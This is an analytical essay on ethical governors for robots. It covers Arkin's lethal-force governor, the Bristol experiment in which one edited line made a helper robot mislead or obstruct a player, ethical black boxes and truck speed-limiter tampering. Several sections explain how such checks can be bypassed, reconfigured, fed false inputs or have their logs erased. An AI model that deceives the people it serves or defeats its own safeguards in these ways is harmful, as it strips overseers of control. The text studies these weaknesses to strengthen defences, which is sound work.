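In 2009, six years before Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published their proposal, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built an ethical governor for armed robots and ran it in simulation. It limits a robot's use of weapons to what is allowed by the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a mission's orders about when its forces may or must fire. They named it after the device James Watt put on steam engines, which cut the steam supply when an engine ran too fast. The US Army Research Office supported the wider project with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM.

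The robot's behavioural controller, which turns goals and sensor data into actions, proposes an action. The governor examines it before it reaches the low-level controllers and the actuators. Its designers describe this arrangement as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before the robot uses lethal force. If ρ is a proposed lethal action and E is the set of ethically acceptable lethal actions, the governor G works like this:

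G(ρ) = ρ if ρ is in E, and G(ρ) = ∅ if it is not

The symbol ∅ stands for the null response, in which the robot does not attack. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also allowed the governor to replace a forbidden action with an acceptable one.

### From sensor data to a veto

The governor starts with *evidential reasoning*, which converts sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into logical statements. For example, TargetDiscriminated means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The governor recomputes these statements every time the controller proposes an action.

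In the next stage, *constraint application*, the governor compares the statements with a database of prohibitions and obligations. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, and short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each entry has a plain-language description, a flag that marks it active or inactive, and a logical form. The prohibition on attacking cultural property has this form:

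TargetDiscriminated ∧ TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both statements are true, the attack is forbidden. Let F₁ to Fₘ be the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the active obligations. The robot may attack only if this formula is true:

TargetDiscriminated ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

The robot may attack only if it has identified the target, no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation does. A lawful attack is therefore allowed only if the mission's orders also require it.

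The last test concerns collateral damage. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, searches the positions from which the robot could release it, and discards any that break a prohibition. It keeps the remaining position with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too great for a target of this importance, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack by sending a suppression message to the *lethality permitter*, a gate between the controller and the actuators, which replaces the attack with non-lethal behaviour. The planning software receives the reason so it can look for another plan.

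### A funeral and a convoy

Two of the test scenarios used a simulated drone armed with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. Its controller proposed to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, loosely based on a real incident in 2006, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The evidence included both TargetDiscriminated and the target's proximity to a cultural landmark, the cemetery, so the prohibition applied and the governor suppressed the attack.

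In the other scenario, an enemy convoy had a hospital to its west, an apartment building to its north and a taxi to its south. An obligation required the drone to attack convoys, and no prohibition applied to this one. The governor rejected a release position that would have damaged the hospital, found one that spared both buildings, and approved a GBU-12 bomb, although the people in the taxi might die. In the designers' invented weapon data, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. The missile might have spared the taxi, but the algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first whose expected harm is acceptable.

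The scenarios show that the logic works as designed when its evidence is correct. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that the designers supplied that evidence in advance. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that the technology of the time could not accurately identify targets in most wartime situations.

### How someone could disable it

The designers call the governor largely a "bolt-on" component. Engineers can add it to a robot without rewriting everything else, which is convenient for research, but it is also easy to remove. The governor takes in an action and sends out an action, so a technician can bypass it by connecting the controller directly to the actuators and still have a working robot. In the simulation, that robot would bomb the funeral, although the designers expected a real controller to have some ethical constraints of its own.

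Commanders need the active flag to reconfigure the governor when rules of engagement change between missions, and the designers also use it to mark operator overrides. But the governor ignores inactive constraints, so changing one field would lift the ban on attacking cultural property. Other settings have similar effects. For example, the prototype rates a target's military importance from 1 to 5, and it tolerates only low collateral damage at level 2 but high collateral damage at level 5. Someone could therefore reduce vetoes by raising that number, even with every prohibition active.

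Changes to long-term memory need *two-key permission*, meaning approval from two people. This hinders a single rogue officer and should stop the robot's own planning software from editing the laws of war stored there. The mission's own constraints, such as the boundaries of the attack zone, are kept in short-term memory and are protected instead by what Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, call the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, this program checks the operator's name, military ID number and latest training date against a server, then makes the operator accept each obligation. Both safeguards are software, so an intruder with root access could edit the stored constraints without going through either.

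The bottleneck makes it harder for the behavioural controller to *bypass* the governor, provided every route to the weapons passes through the bottleneck. Another program that can send commands to the low-level controllers would avoid it. The governor also checks only lethal actions, so it might never check a command to drive a heavy vehicle through a crowd if the robot classifies that as ordinary movement.

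*Input falsification* doesn't require access to the governor. If someone deletes the cemetery from the robot's map, the statement about a cultural landmark never appears, so the prohibition doesn't apply. Nothing in the design hinders *replacement from below*, which would remove the governor, its database and the two-key rule together.

#### Failing open and failing closed

The robot fails closed if all its obligations are missing, because the formula is then false and the robot can't attack. If all the prohibitions are missing, the part of the formula that contains them is automatically true, and the robot can attack anything an obligation covers. Missing evidence doesn't always prevent an attack either. The robot holds its fire if it can't identify its target, but not if it has lost its map of hospitals and cemeteries.

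If the whole governor crashes, the gate's default determines whether the robot can still attack. In the design, the governor sends a suppression message for a forbidden attack and a permission for an acceptable one. The gate would fail closed if it stayed shut until it received a permission. If it instead stayed open until it received a suppression message, it would fail open, and an attacker could bypass the governor just by stopping its process.

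A companion component, the ethical adaptor, keeps a running score that the designers call guilt. The score rises when an attack causes more harm than the governor predicted or when people criticise the robot's conduct. As it rises, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. The score can't fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it. But commanders or designers set the limits, and the formula adds less guilt on more important missions, so this safeguard can also be reconfigured.

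Arkin's governor sits roughly where the Ethical Substrate Requirement would put a check, yet almost nothing protects it from a person who controls the robot's computer. A check's position determines which commands it can examine but does not limit who can alter it.

### The case for an override

Arkin's design lets humans set aside the laws of war, which seems to defeat its purpose. Arkin and colleagues defend this with an argument from the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer distinguishes four attitudes to the laws of war: people may ignore them when breaking them seems useful, let them erode because the cause seems urgent, obey them whatever the consequences, or override them only in the face of imminent catastrophe. He argues that a leader who overrides the laws must accept the guilt, because the rights they protect still stand.

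Arkin and his co-authors conclude that the robot should always obey its rules, but that humans might have the power to override them in a catastrophe. The robot would then become an extension of the soldier rather than an autonomous machine, and the soldier would take full responsibility. An override that allows an attack would need separate, validated messages from two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. Neither message could originate on the robot. The operator would first have to read and acknowledge each rule being overridden. The system would also report the override to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities for review. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that this review would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks.

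Stopping an attack is much easier and takes one person. The design handles both cases by combining the governor's verdict with the override through an *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

| Governor's verdict | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

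Taken literally, this design is dangerous because the override reverses whatever verdict the governor currently gives. An operator might use it to stop an attack that the governor has approved, and a moment later the governor might detect a hospital and change its verdict to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the result switches to "can fire", although nobody has authorised an attack. Separate controls for stopping and permitting an attack would avoid the problem, as long as the stop control always took precedence.

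The authors also generally advise against using the override and write that "it may be wise to omit it entirely", since the robot could then err only by failing to fire. Omitting it would also help against tampering, because an attacker who steals two sets of credentials can use the override to carry out a forbidden action without altering any code. But soldiers who believe they need to fire and have no authorised way to do so have a strong motive to remove the governor. An authorised override at least leaves a record outside the robot, a form of tamper evidence that rewiring the weapon would not produce.

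The paper also recommends warning the operator of the consequences when someone removes the ethical architecture. When an operator fires the weapon directly, the first pull of the trigger should display any violations and only the second should fire. These warnings could make a hesitant soldier reconsider, but they would not stop a soldier determined to proceed.

### Later governors

In an interview on Robohub, Arkin said that the architecture was meant to work beyond the battlefield, and mentioned a version for health care. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes this governor, which monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can weaken control of the facial muscles, so caregivers miss expressions and may treat patients worse. When the governor detects a sign of trouble, such as a raised voice, the robot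 speaks or gestures to ease the situation. Because the governor intervenes rather than giving permission, it fails open. If someone switches it off, the conversation continues, and the people in the room may not notice.

The same survey proposes splitting a governor into several evidential reasoners, for matters such as safety and privacy, and one arbiter that weighs their findings. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately. An attacker would still only need to disable the arbiter or falsify one reasoner's findings. Researchers at Bristol built robots that simulate the consequences of possible actions before choosing one.

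A more recent design replaces most of the hand-written rules with a neural network. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, described a governor for a robot arm in March 2026. It reads a written description of the arm's task and uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to estimate the probability p that the task is unethical. They had trained the model further on a collection of everyday moral judgements. The governor then calculates a risk score:

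R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2V

Here m is the larger of the probabilities of "unsafe" and "acceptable", and V is the variance of the two. If R is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task; otherwise it moves to a safe pose. The extra terms are meant to account for uncertainty, but with only two outcomes they depend entirely on p, and R always rises with p, so a threshold on p alone could give the same decisions.

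The model classified about 73 per cent of the test descriptions correctly. It labelled about a third of the unethical ones acceptable (419 of 1,285). Its error on new examples grew during training while its error on the training examples fell, a sign that it was memorising the training examples. The trials of the arm were simulations based on task descriptions.

The paper describes no protection against alteration. Anyone who can change the threshold can disable this governor. R never exceeds about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.8 would let every task through. Rewording the task may be even easier. The governor does not check the scene, so "hand the patient a cup" gets the same score whatever is in the cup. The robot takes its safe pose only when the score is high, so the pose does not protect people from a dangerous task that scores too low.

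### Governors that cannot be separated

These governors are easy to remove, which raises the question of whether a robot's governor could be made inseparable from the rest of its software. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, approach this question through Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, a science-fiction series about a security cyborg that has hacked its own governor module. The cyborg worked out the module's codes from company specifications it had downloaded, and the module did not stop the cyborg from disabling it.

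Slocombe and Dennis distinguish two designs. An *adjacent* governor approves or vetoes actions that another part of the system has chosen. It needs less processing, but someone can separate it from the system and perhaps hack it. An *integral* governor is part of the reasoning that produces the actions, so the system cannot reason without it. They find that existing governors tend to be adjacent, mainly because a simple module with clear rules is easier to analyse than the complex system it checks. They also discuss Vanderelst and Winfield's warning that such a module is a single point of failure and an obvious target for hackers. They leave open which design is better, and ask how a governor that can be switched off benefits anyone who does not want to act unethically.

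One answer is that operators need to correct a governor when it is wrong, and the 2026 governor was wrong in more than a quarter of its test cases. An integral governor would be harder to correct for the same reason it would be harder to remove. It would amount to coupling, but engineers would lose the small, separate module they can verify.

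## The Bristol experiments that turned an ethical robot into an unethical one

Someone who wants to misuse a robot can make a small edit that leaves its ethical governor running normally but turns it against the people it was meant to help. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield demonstrated this at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory with two small humanoid robots and a guessing game. They released the results in 2016 and published them again in 2018 with a gloomier conclusion.

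### The shell game

Vanderelst and Winfield begin with an imaginary scene in which a person plays a shell game against a swindler and has to guess which cup hides a ball. The person's robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision. If the person is about to choose the wrong cup, Walter points to the correct one.

In the laboratory, two NAO robots, each 60 centimetres tall, took the two roles. One was Walter, the assistant, and the other stood in for the human player. Two marked spots on the floor of a small arena served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. At the start of each trial, Walter received the location of the correct button, and the player set off towards one of the two without knowing which was correct. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots.

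The assistant had an *ethical layer*, a program added to an ordinary robot controller. About once a second, the layer went through three steps:

1. *Generation.* It listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. *Prediction.* It inferred the player's goal from the player's direction of travel, then simulated each action to predict where both robots would end up. If their paths came within half a metre of each other, the simulation stopped them there, because both robots had obstacle avoidance. If the assistant pointed to a button, the simulation assumed that the player would go to it.
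3. *Evaluation.* It scored the predicted outcomes and enforced the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score for each robot depended on d, the distance in metres between its predicted final position and the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, one a quarter of a metre away scores 0.5, and one a metre away scores more than 0.999. The formula therefore does little more than distinguish the wrong button from anywhere else.

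### One changed line

The layer then combined the player's score, q(player), and the assistant's score, q(assistant), into a single total. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that did this.

| Version | Total score | If the player heads for the correct button | If the player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q(player) | The assistant does nothing | The assistant points to the correct button and the player changes course |
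| Competitive | q(assistant) | The assistant walks to the correct button and blocks the player | The assistant walks to the correct button and lets the player lose |
| Aggressive | −q(player) | The assistant points to the wrong button and the player changes course | The assistant does nothing |

The published plots show three runs of each situation for each version, 18 in all. That is too few to measure how reliably the robots behaved, but enough to show that the edit works. The player was easy to mislead, however, because its program made it follow any pointing gesture. A person who had lost money twice on Walter's advice would probably stop taking it, so a real saboteur would do better with a robot that gave bad advice only occasionally.

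### The shared-machinery argument

Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising". Whether it is helping people or cheating them, a robot must predict what they will do, know what they want and work out how its own actions will affect them. The better a robot understands people, the more useful it is to someone who wants to exploit them. In the 2016 version, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, but concluded that preventing unethical ones is beyond the scope of engineering and needs regulation and legislation.

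This danger is smaller in a governor that only vetoes actions. If someone reverses its verdicts, the robot can carry out only the bad actions that its planner already proposes. The Bristol layer also generates actions. Without the layer, the assistant has no goal and stands still, but with the layer reversed, it cheats the player. Removing this robot's ethical layer is therefore safer than leaving it in place once it has been corrupted.

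However, the argument is weaker as a reason to leave ethics out of robots altogether. Even without an ethical layer, a driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk so that it can avoid them. Leaving out the layer would remove the scoring rule, which is the easy part to write, but keep the predictions that a saboteur would want.

The experiments show how little an intruder has to do once inside, which makes it more important to keep intruders out. They do not show that every protection would fail. Vanderelst and Winfield had the source code and control of the robots, so they could edit the line without having to defeat a password, a digital signature or protected memory.

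Readers of a 2016 blog post about Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment made a similar objection. One wrote that the failure of one design does not prove that every design must fail. Another proposed a separate processor, wired directly to the motor controls, that would predict the result of each pending command and shut down the motors if the command would harm a person. A third idea was to use one evaluation to judge both whether an action is ethical and whether it is effective. Reversing that evaluation would then give the robot a bad aim but also make it choose poor ways to achieve it. This coupling might defeat the minus sign that produced the aggressive robot. It would not obviously stop the competitive edit, which replaces the player's score with the assistant's without reversing anything.

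The case for legislation has a similar weakness. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt technical protections because these would not deter the most determined hackers, but a statute would not deter those hackers either, and it cannot be enforced if nobody notices that a line of code has changed. Their claim holds if it means that engineering cannot guarantee security. But many people who might alter a robot, such as a technician who wants faster deliveries, are not very determined, and moderately strong protections would stop them.

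### Would a check in the operating system have blocked the change?

An operating system could have refused to run an ethical layer whose code lacked a valid signature. This would have stopped an intruder who had neither the signing key nor the power to switch off the check, but not the manufacturer, who holds the key, or a thief who installs another operating system. The check would also have to run on the same computer as the ethical layer. In Bristol a desktop computer controlled the robots over Wi-Fi, so if the ethical layer ran there, a signature check in the NAO's own operating system would not have covered it.

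As in the drug-selling example, a check on each action, such as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's ethical substrate, would have had too little information, because all three versions of the assistant chose from the same five actions. To tell a helpful gesture from a deceitful one, the substrate would need data on which button was correct, where the player was going and what the player wanted. That would make it a second ethical layer, which could still be worthwhile because a saboteur would have to find and reverse both layers.

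The competitive robot also exploited a low-level safety rule. Obstacle avoidance ran unchanged on both robots in every version, and the assistant won by stepping into the player's path, where the player's own obstacle avoidance stopped it. Something similar could happen in a hospital where a delivery robot predicts nurses' paths to keep out of their way. If someone reversed that rule, the robot would repeatedly obstruct the nurses while moving at a speed its collision monitor permits.

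### Winfield's change of mind

In August 2016, Winfield thought that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that engineers might have to build such robots because of driverless cars. By February 2018 he was "not so sure", as he wrote in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). He believed that, even with strong governance, the risk of someone compromising a robot's ethics raised very serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. The published paper reaches the same conclusion and lists three sources of risk.

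Unscrupulous manufacturers might add subtle unethical behaviour to their robots to exploit naive customers or gain a market advantage. Vanderelst and Winfield compare this to Volkswagen's 2015 diesel emissions scandal. They see no technical remedy, and rely on the damage to a company's reputation if it is caught, with some encouragement from ethical standards.

User-adjustable settings could let an owner or a support engineer move the robot's behavior outside acceptable limits, by mistake or on purpose. The proposed remedy is to hard-code the ethics so that neither can change them. This prevents simple reconfiguration, but also prevents a hospital from correcting a bad rule without going back to the manufacturer.

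They consider hackers the most serious risk because an attacker might change the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. They argue that explicit ethics makes a robot "uniquely vulnerable" because it concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules. This also helps defenders, since engineers can sign, isolate and inspect one short file of rules much more easily than rules scattered through a million lines of code.

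Against hackers they consider strong encryption and a secure server that would authenticate the robot's rules. The two versions of the paper differ on what should happen if authentication fails. In the 2016 version the whole robot would be disabled (failing closed), while in the 2018 version it would lose only its ethical layer and keep running (failing open). Failing open makes sense for Walter, which is harmless without an ethical layer. It would be a poor choice for a hospital robot that relies on its ethical layer to decide who may take morphine, because a thief could switch off the protection by jamming the network.

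Winfield (2018) still maintains that all robots should be implicitly ethical, meaning that engineers design them to avoid harm. Explicitly ethical robots, by contrast, reason about ethics. The dispute was also about a largely experimental technology. In 2019 Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, counted five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots and knew of no explicitly ethical machine in real-world use. The group wanted every ethical decision by any such machine to be logged, and people to review all of those decisions during a probationary period.

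### Proving that the layer follows its rules

Winfield and his colleagues were also trying to make ethical layers more trustworthy. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied an earlier robot from the Bristol laboratory that tried to keep people, played by other small robots, from falling into a hole. In physical trials with one person in danger, the robot always diverted that person by moving into their path. With two people in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

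Trials cover only some of the situations a robot might meet, so a more thorough method is *model checking*, which tests whether a stated property holds in every state that a model of the program can reach. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the decision program in a form that a model checker could handle and placed it in a simulated five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. They could not prove that nobody would fall in, because the second person did so with a probability of about 72 per cent. The robot's first move took it to a far corner and put the hole between it and that person. They did prove that if the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to that person, the person never fell in.

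They then checked the decision program by itself. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, such as a human in the hole or a robot in a collision, for a total of 65,536 cases. The program never chose an action that would put a human in the hole unless all the other actions would too.

A program with its priorities reversed would fail this test, so repeating the test after every update could expose an edit like the one that made Walter aggressive. But the line that Vanderelst and Winfield edited was a numerical formula, which model checkers handle badly because arbitrary values create an enormous number of states. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with an ordered list of comparisons, which is also easier for people to read. They based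 the list on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because those laws are simple and well known. The layer first compares how close each possible task would bring a human to danger, then how well each obeys a human's order, and then how much danger each poses to the robot.

The Bristol experiments tested the ethical layer on NAO robots in an arena with one object marked as dangerous and another as safe. By default, the ethical robot avoided the dangerous object, but it walked there when ordered. When a second robot, playing the human, headed for the dangerous object, the ethical robot disregarded its other goals and intercepted it. The paper reports one trial for each of five set-ups and describes each trial as representative of several.

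When the robot had two tasks to choose between, the computer took less than a minute to prove that the layer always respects each law, exploring 1,192 states. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. They succeeded only after assuming that if task A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each proof then took about three days and covered 1.7 million states. They considered three tasks sufficient for this layer, although in the rescue trials the robot chose among five.

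The proofs would miss some kinds of tampering. The model checker takes the result of each comparison as an input and checks every possible result, but it does not examine the code that produces it. If someone reversed the "less than" sign in the function that compares distances to danger, the robot would prefer tasks that bring people closer to harm, and every proof would still succeed. Someone could also tamper with the thresholds. The layer ignores differences between tasks that it rates as safe enough, and Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for the robot's own danger could make it more inclined to protect itself. Either change would be easier to find in a list of named rules than in a formula, but only if someone inspected the rules.

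### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that if the recorder stored the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision, and engineers could correct it.

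Bremner and colleagues built a recorder into their ethical layer. It logs, with timestamps, the robots' positions, the tasks considered and their scores, the layer's beliefs, and the rule it applied.

With a record like this, an investigator could see that the aggressive Walter misled the player by design, without reading its source code. If the player were walking towards the correct button, the log would show a score of about −1 for doing nothing and about −0.08 for pointing to the wrong button. The robot would choose to point because that score is higher. The log would also show, next to that score, the robot's prediction that pointing would send the player to the wrong button.

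A lock could have prevented the deception, whereas a recorder only helps people discover it afterwards. But a lock does not stop the manufacturer or the hospital's administrators, who have legitimate keys, while a recorder can show what they did. It also captures honest mistakes, which are probably more common than sabotage, and it doesn't obstruct an engineer who needs to correct a bad rule.

Like the log that Abela and colleagues designed, a recorder will not deter a thief, who can be stopped only by a lock. It can deter people who have something to lose, but only if outsiders can read the data. Bremner and colleagues complain that companies whose partly autonomous vehicles carry recorders have let only their own experts see the data.

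#### The draft standard

After building trial recorders for two kinds of small robot, the e-puck and MIRO, the Bristol group and colleagues at Oxford wrote a specification for such recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a first draft for comment. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. By default it stores motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera image every ten. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct a collision in a hospital corridor from readings two seconds apart.

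The draft defines the black box as a system for "securely recording" data but specifies little security. Each record ends with a checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum. This detects accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum. Tamper-evident logs secured by hardware would make such edits visible, but the draft leaves hardware out of its scope.

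A saboteur might not need to edit the records. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so someone could reverse a rule for a day, restore it, and let the robot run until the evidence is gone. The draft makes the fields for the robot's decisions and the reasons for them optional, so a manufacturer could comply and record nothing about the robot's ethics. The draft also has no dedicated field for a fingerprint of the decision software, which would show that someone had changed the code, although manufacturers may define their own fields.

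#### Black boxes in 2025 and 2026

The researchers have tested the idea by staging accidents. RoboTIPS, the project behind the draft standard, reported that investigators in a pilot exercise correctly deduced the robot's role. In a more complicated simulation involving an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears, the investigators worked out "with reasonable accuracy" what had happened and why (Winfield, 2025). Investigating sabotage would be harder, because the person who altered the robot might have altered the log as well.

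Decisions are harder to explain when a robot relies on a neural network. Bremner and colleagues could log the rule behind each decision because their layer used explicit rules, but a neural network turns sensor data into a command through millions of numerical parameters. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that stops suddenly, causing a worker to collide with it, and investigators cannot find out why it stopped. The paper proposes recording why the robot chose one action over the alternatives. For a neural network, this record would be a reconstruction, and it may be less faithful than a log of explicit rules.

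Other recent designs address the weak points of the 2022 draft more directly. *IoXT* (2026) warns that people can manipulate an unprotected record, and proposes a recorder spread across all the connected devices involved in an accident. When something goes wrong, the devices would protect the relevant data from being altered or overwritten by later records. They would also record which model and policy were active, which could reveal a substituted rule if the devices reported it truthfully.

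*AUDITA* (2026) presents its certified record as the successor to the ethical black box for systems in which several autonomous agents act for different parties. In addition to logging, it estimates who contributed to a bad outcome and by how much. After an accident with a hospital robot, that could mean dividing responsibility among the manufacturer, the hospital and the supplier of the planning software. None of them is likely to accept the result if another could have edited the log.

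## Vehicle speed limiters

A truck's speed limiter is part of the firmware of the engine computer, which controls the fuel. That puts it about as close to the actuators as the Ethical Substrate Requirement would put a robot's ethical check, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's comparison of a removable check to a car's speed limiter makes it sound as if limiters fail because they are add-ons. *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) reports that Australia has required limiters on new heavy trucks since 1990 and that a 1992 directive brought them to the European Union. There are therefore decades of experience of how people defeat limiters and whether limiters do any good despite this, which nobody has for robot governors.

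### From shaft rotation to road speed

A truck's engine computer calculates road speed from the rotation of the transmission's output shaft, which drives the rear axle. *Speed Limiters* (Clarke, 2007), which answers questions from Canada's transport department on behalf of North American truck makers, explains the calculation. A sensor produces a fixed number of electrical pulses, usually 16, each time the shaft turns. Gears in the axle make the wheels turn more slowly than the shaft, by a factor called the axle ratio. Each turn of a wheel moves the truck forward by the circumference of the tyre.

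Let f be the number of pulses per second, n the number of pulses per turn of the shaft, a the axle ratio, and r the tyre's rolling radius, roughly the height of the wheel's centre above the road. The speed is

v = 2πrf / (na)

When a vehicle reaches the set speed, its computer restricts fuel to the engine. It does not apply the brakes, so a truck can still exceed the limit while coasting downhill.

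The computer receives f from the sensor, but somebody has to type in n, a and r, and the limiter is only as accurate as those three numbers. On a truck with a rolling radius of 0.50 metres, an axle ratio of 3.5 and a limit of 105 km/h (29.2 metres per second), a computer with the correct settings restricts the fuel at about 520 pulses per second. If someone enters a radius of 0.46 metres instead, the calculated speed doesn't reach 105 km/h until the sensor produces about 565 pulses per second. By then the wheels are turning 10.1 times a second, and each turn of the real tyre covers 3.14 metres, so the truck is moving at 31.7 metres per second, or 114 km/h. The speedometer still shows 105 because it generally uses the same settings.

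If the subscript e marks a value that someone has entered, the general rule is

true top speed = set speed × (r / rₑ) × (aₑ / a) × (nₑ / n)

A truck therefore exceeds its limit if the entered radius is too small, or if the entered axle ratio or pulse count is too large. By the formula, a larger tyre setting makes the registered speed higher than the true speed, which keeps the truck below its limit. Plonka and colleagues write that a larger setting makes the registered speed lower. They may have meant larger tyres with an unchanged setting, in which case they would be correct.

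A wrong wheel radius defeated the hospital robot's collision monitor in the same way.

### Getting round the limit

Manufacturers give the password for the speed limiter's settings to the truck's owner. In 2007, the software and cables needed to change them cost roughly $500 to $1,150. This suited the limiter's original purpose, which was to let trucking companies save fuel by restraining their own drivers. Clarke called the owner's control of the password a key principle in preventing improper changes. But once a law requires the limit, the owner may want to break it, and an owner who drives the truck has a motive to raise the limit and the password needed to do it.

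The crudest method is to raise the set speed, which is reconfiguration and easy for an inspector to find. Changing the tyre or axle value is harder to spot because the set speed still reads 105. This change is made in the settings menu, but it has the same effect as input falsification because the limiter works properly on a false speed. Some engines also have a reward feature that allows a higher speed to drivers who save fuel. Plonka and colleagues report that owners abuse it by rewarding drivers for something trivial, such as not idling all day.

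American regulators also worried about cruder attacks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle makers, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking companies. Their joint proposal (NHTSA and FMCSA, 2016) listed hacking the engine computer to disable the limiter (removal), adding a device that sends the computer a false signal (input falsification), and installing a different computer that has no limit (replacement from below).

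Bypass is missing from their list, probably because the computer that limits the speed also meters the fuel, so disconnecting it stops the truck from running. The 2015 proposal left out this coupling. The coupling protects the computer but does little to protect the speed setting of 105 or the tyre radius, because the engine runs just as well with false values.

Some engine software checks whether the speed signal is plausible, given the gear and the engine speed, and logs a fault if it isn't. Such a check could catch a false signal from the shaft but would miss a false tyre radius, because tyre size doesn't affect how fast the shaft turns in a given gear.

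#### Inspecting a limiter

Officers in Ontario and Quebec used to plug a reader called the EZ-Tap into a truck's engine computer to display its speed limiter setting. Menzies reports in *Enforcement teams toss speed limiter inspection tool* that they stopped after an American trucking company, whose truck had shown a setting of 116 km/h, challenged the charge. The company's expert witness wrote that manufacturers use as many as 15 parameters to limit speed, so one or two of them usually aren't enough to establish a truck's maximum speed. Engineers working for Ontario's transport ministry compared the reader with the manufacturer's software and found that the reader displayed the right setting on every Freightliner tractor they tested.

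The two findings are compatible because a reader can accurately report a setting that doesn't determine the truck's speed. Prosecutors dropped the case on the morning of the trial in October 2019. Both provinces stopped using the reader, Ontario partly because the device couldn't identify evasion.

Officers now measure speed with a laser, and an owner cannot falsify the reading by changing settings in the engine computer. Under Ontario law, officers may assume that any truck travelling at 115 km/h or more has no working limiter. The margin above 105 km/h allows for speed gained on hills. But this margin also lets the truck in the example, which travels at 114 km/h with its false tyre radius, escape a limiter charge, though its driver could still get an ordinary speeding ticket.

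### What Ontario's law achieved

Ontario's law took effect on 1 January 2009, the same day as a matching one in Quebec. Ontario's law limits most trucks with a maximum loaded weight above 11,793 kilograms to 105 km/h, slightly above the 100 km/h speed limit on the province's fastest roads. Plonka and colleagues, who worked for the province's transport ministry, compared police reports of collisions in 2006–2008 with those in 2010–2012. They left out 2009 because the ministry was still phasing in the law.

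The study measured the share of speeding drivers among those police judged to have contributed to a collision. Using a share rather than a count allows for changes in the amount of truck traffic.

| At-fault drivers on 100 km/h roads | Speeding, 2006–2008 | Speeding, 2010–2012 | Fall in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trucks | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) | 72.7% |
| All other vehicles | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) | 29.7% |

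After allowing for the trend among other drivers, truck drivers' share fell by a further 61 per cent. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 11 drivers in the later period, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the counts in the table, runs from 24 to 80 per cent.

The comparison group is also a poor match because it consists mostly of cars. Buses and lighter trucks, which don't need limiters, would have been a better match, but they had too few collisions. However, many large fleets had voluntarily limited their trucks' speed before 2009, so the study may understate the effect of limiters.

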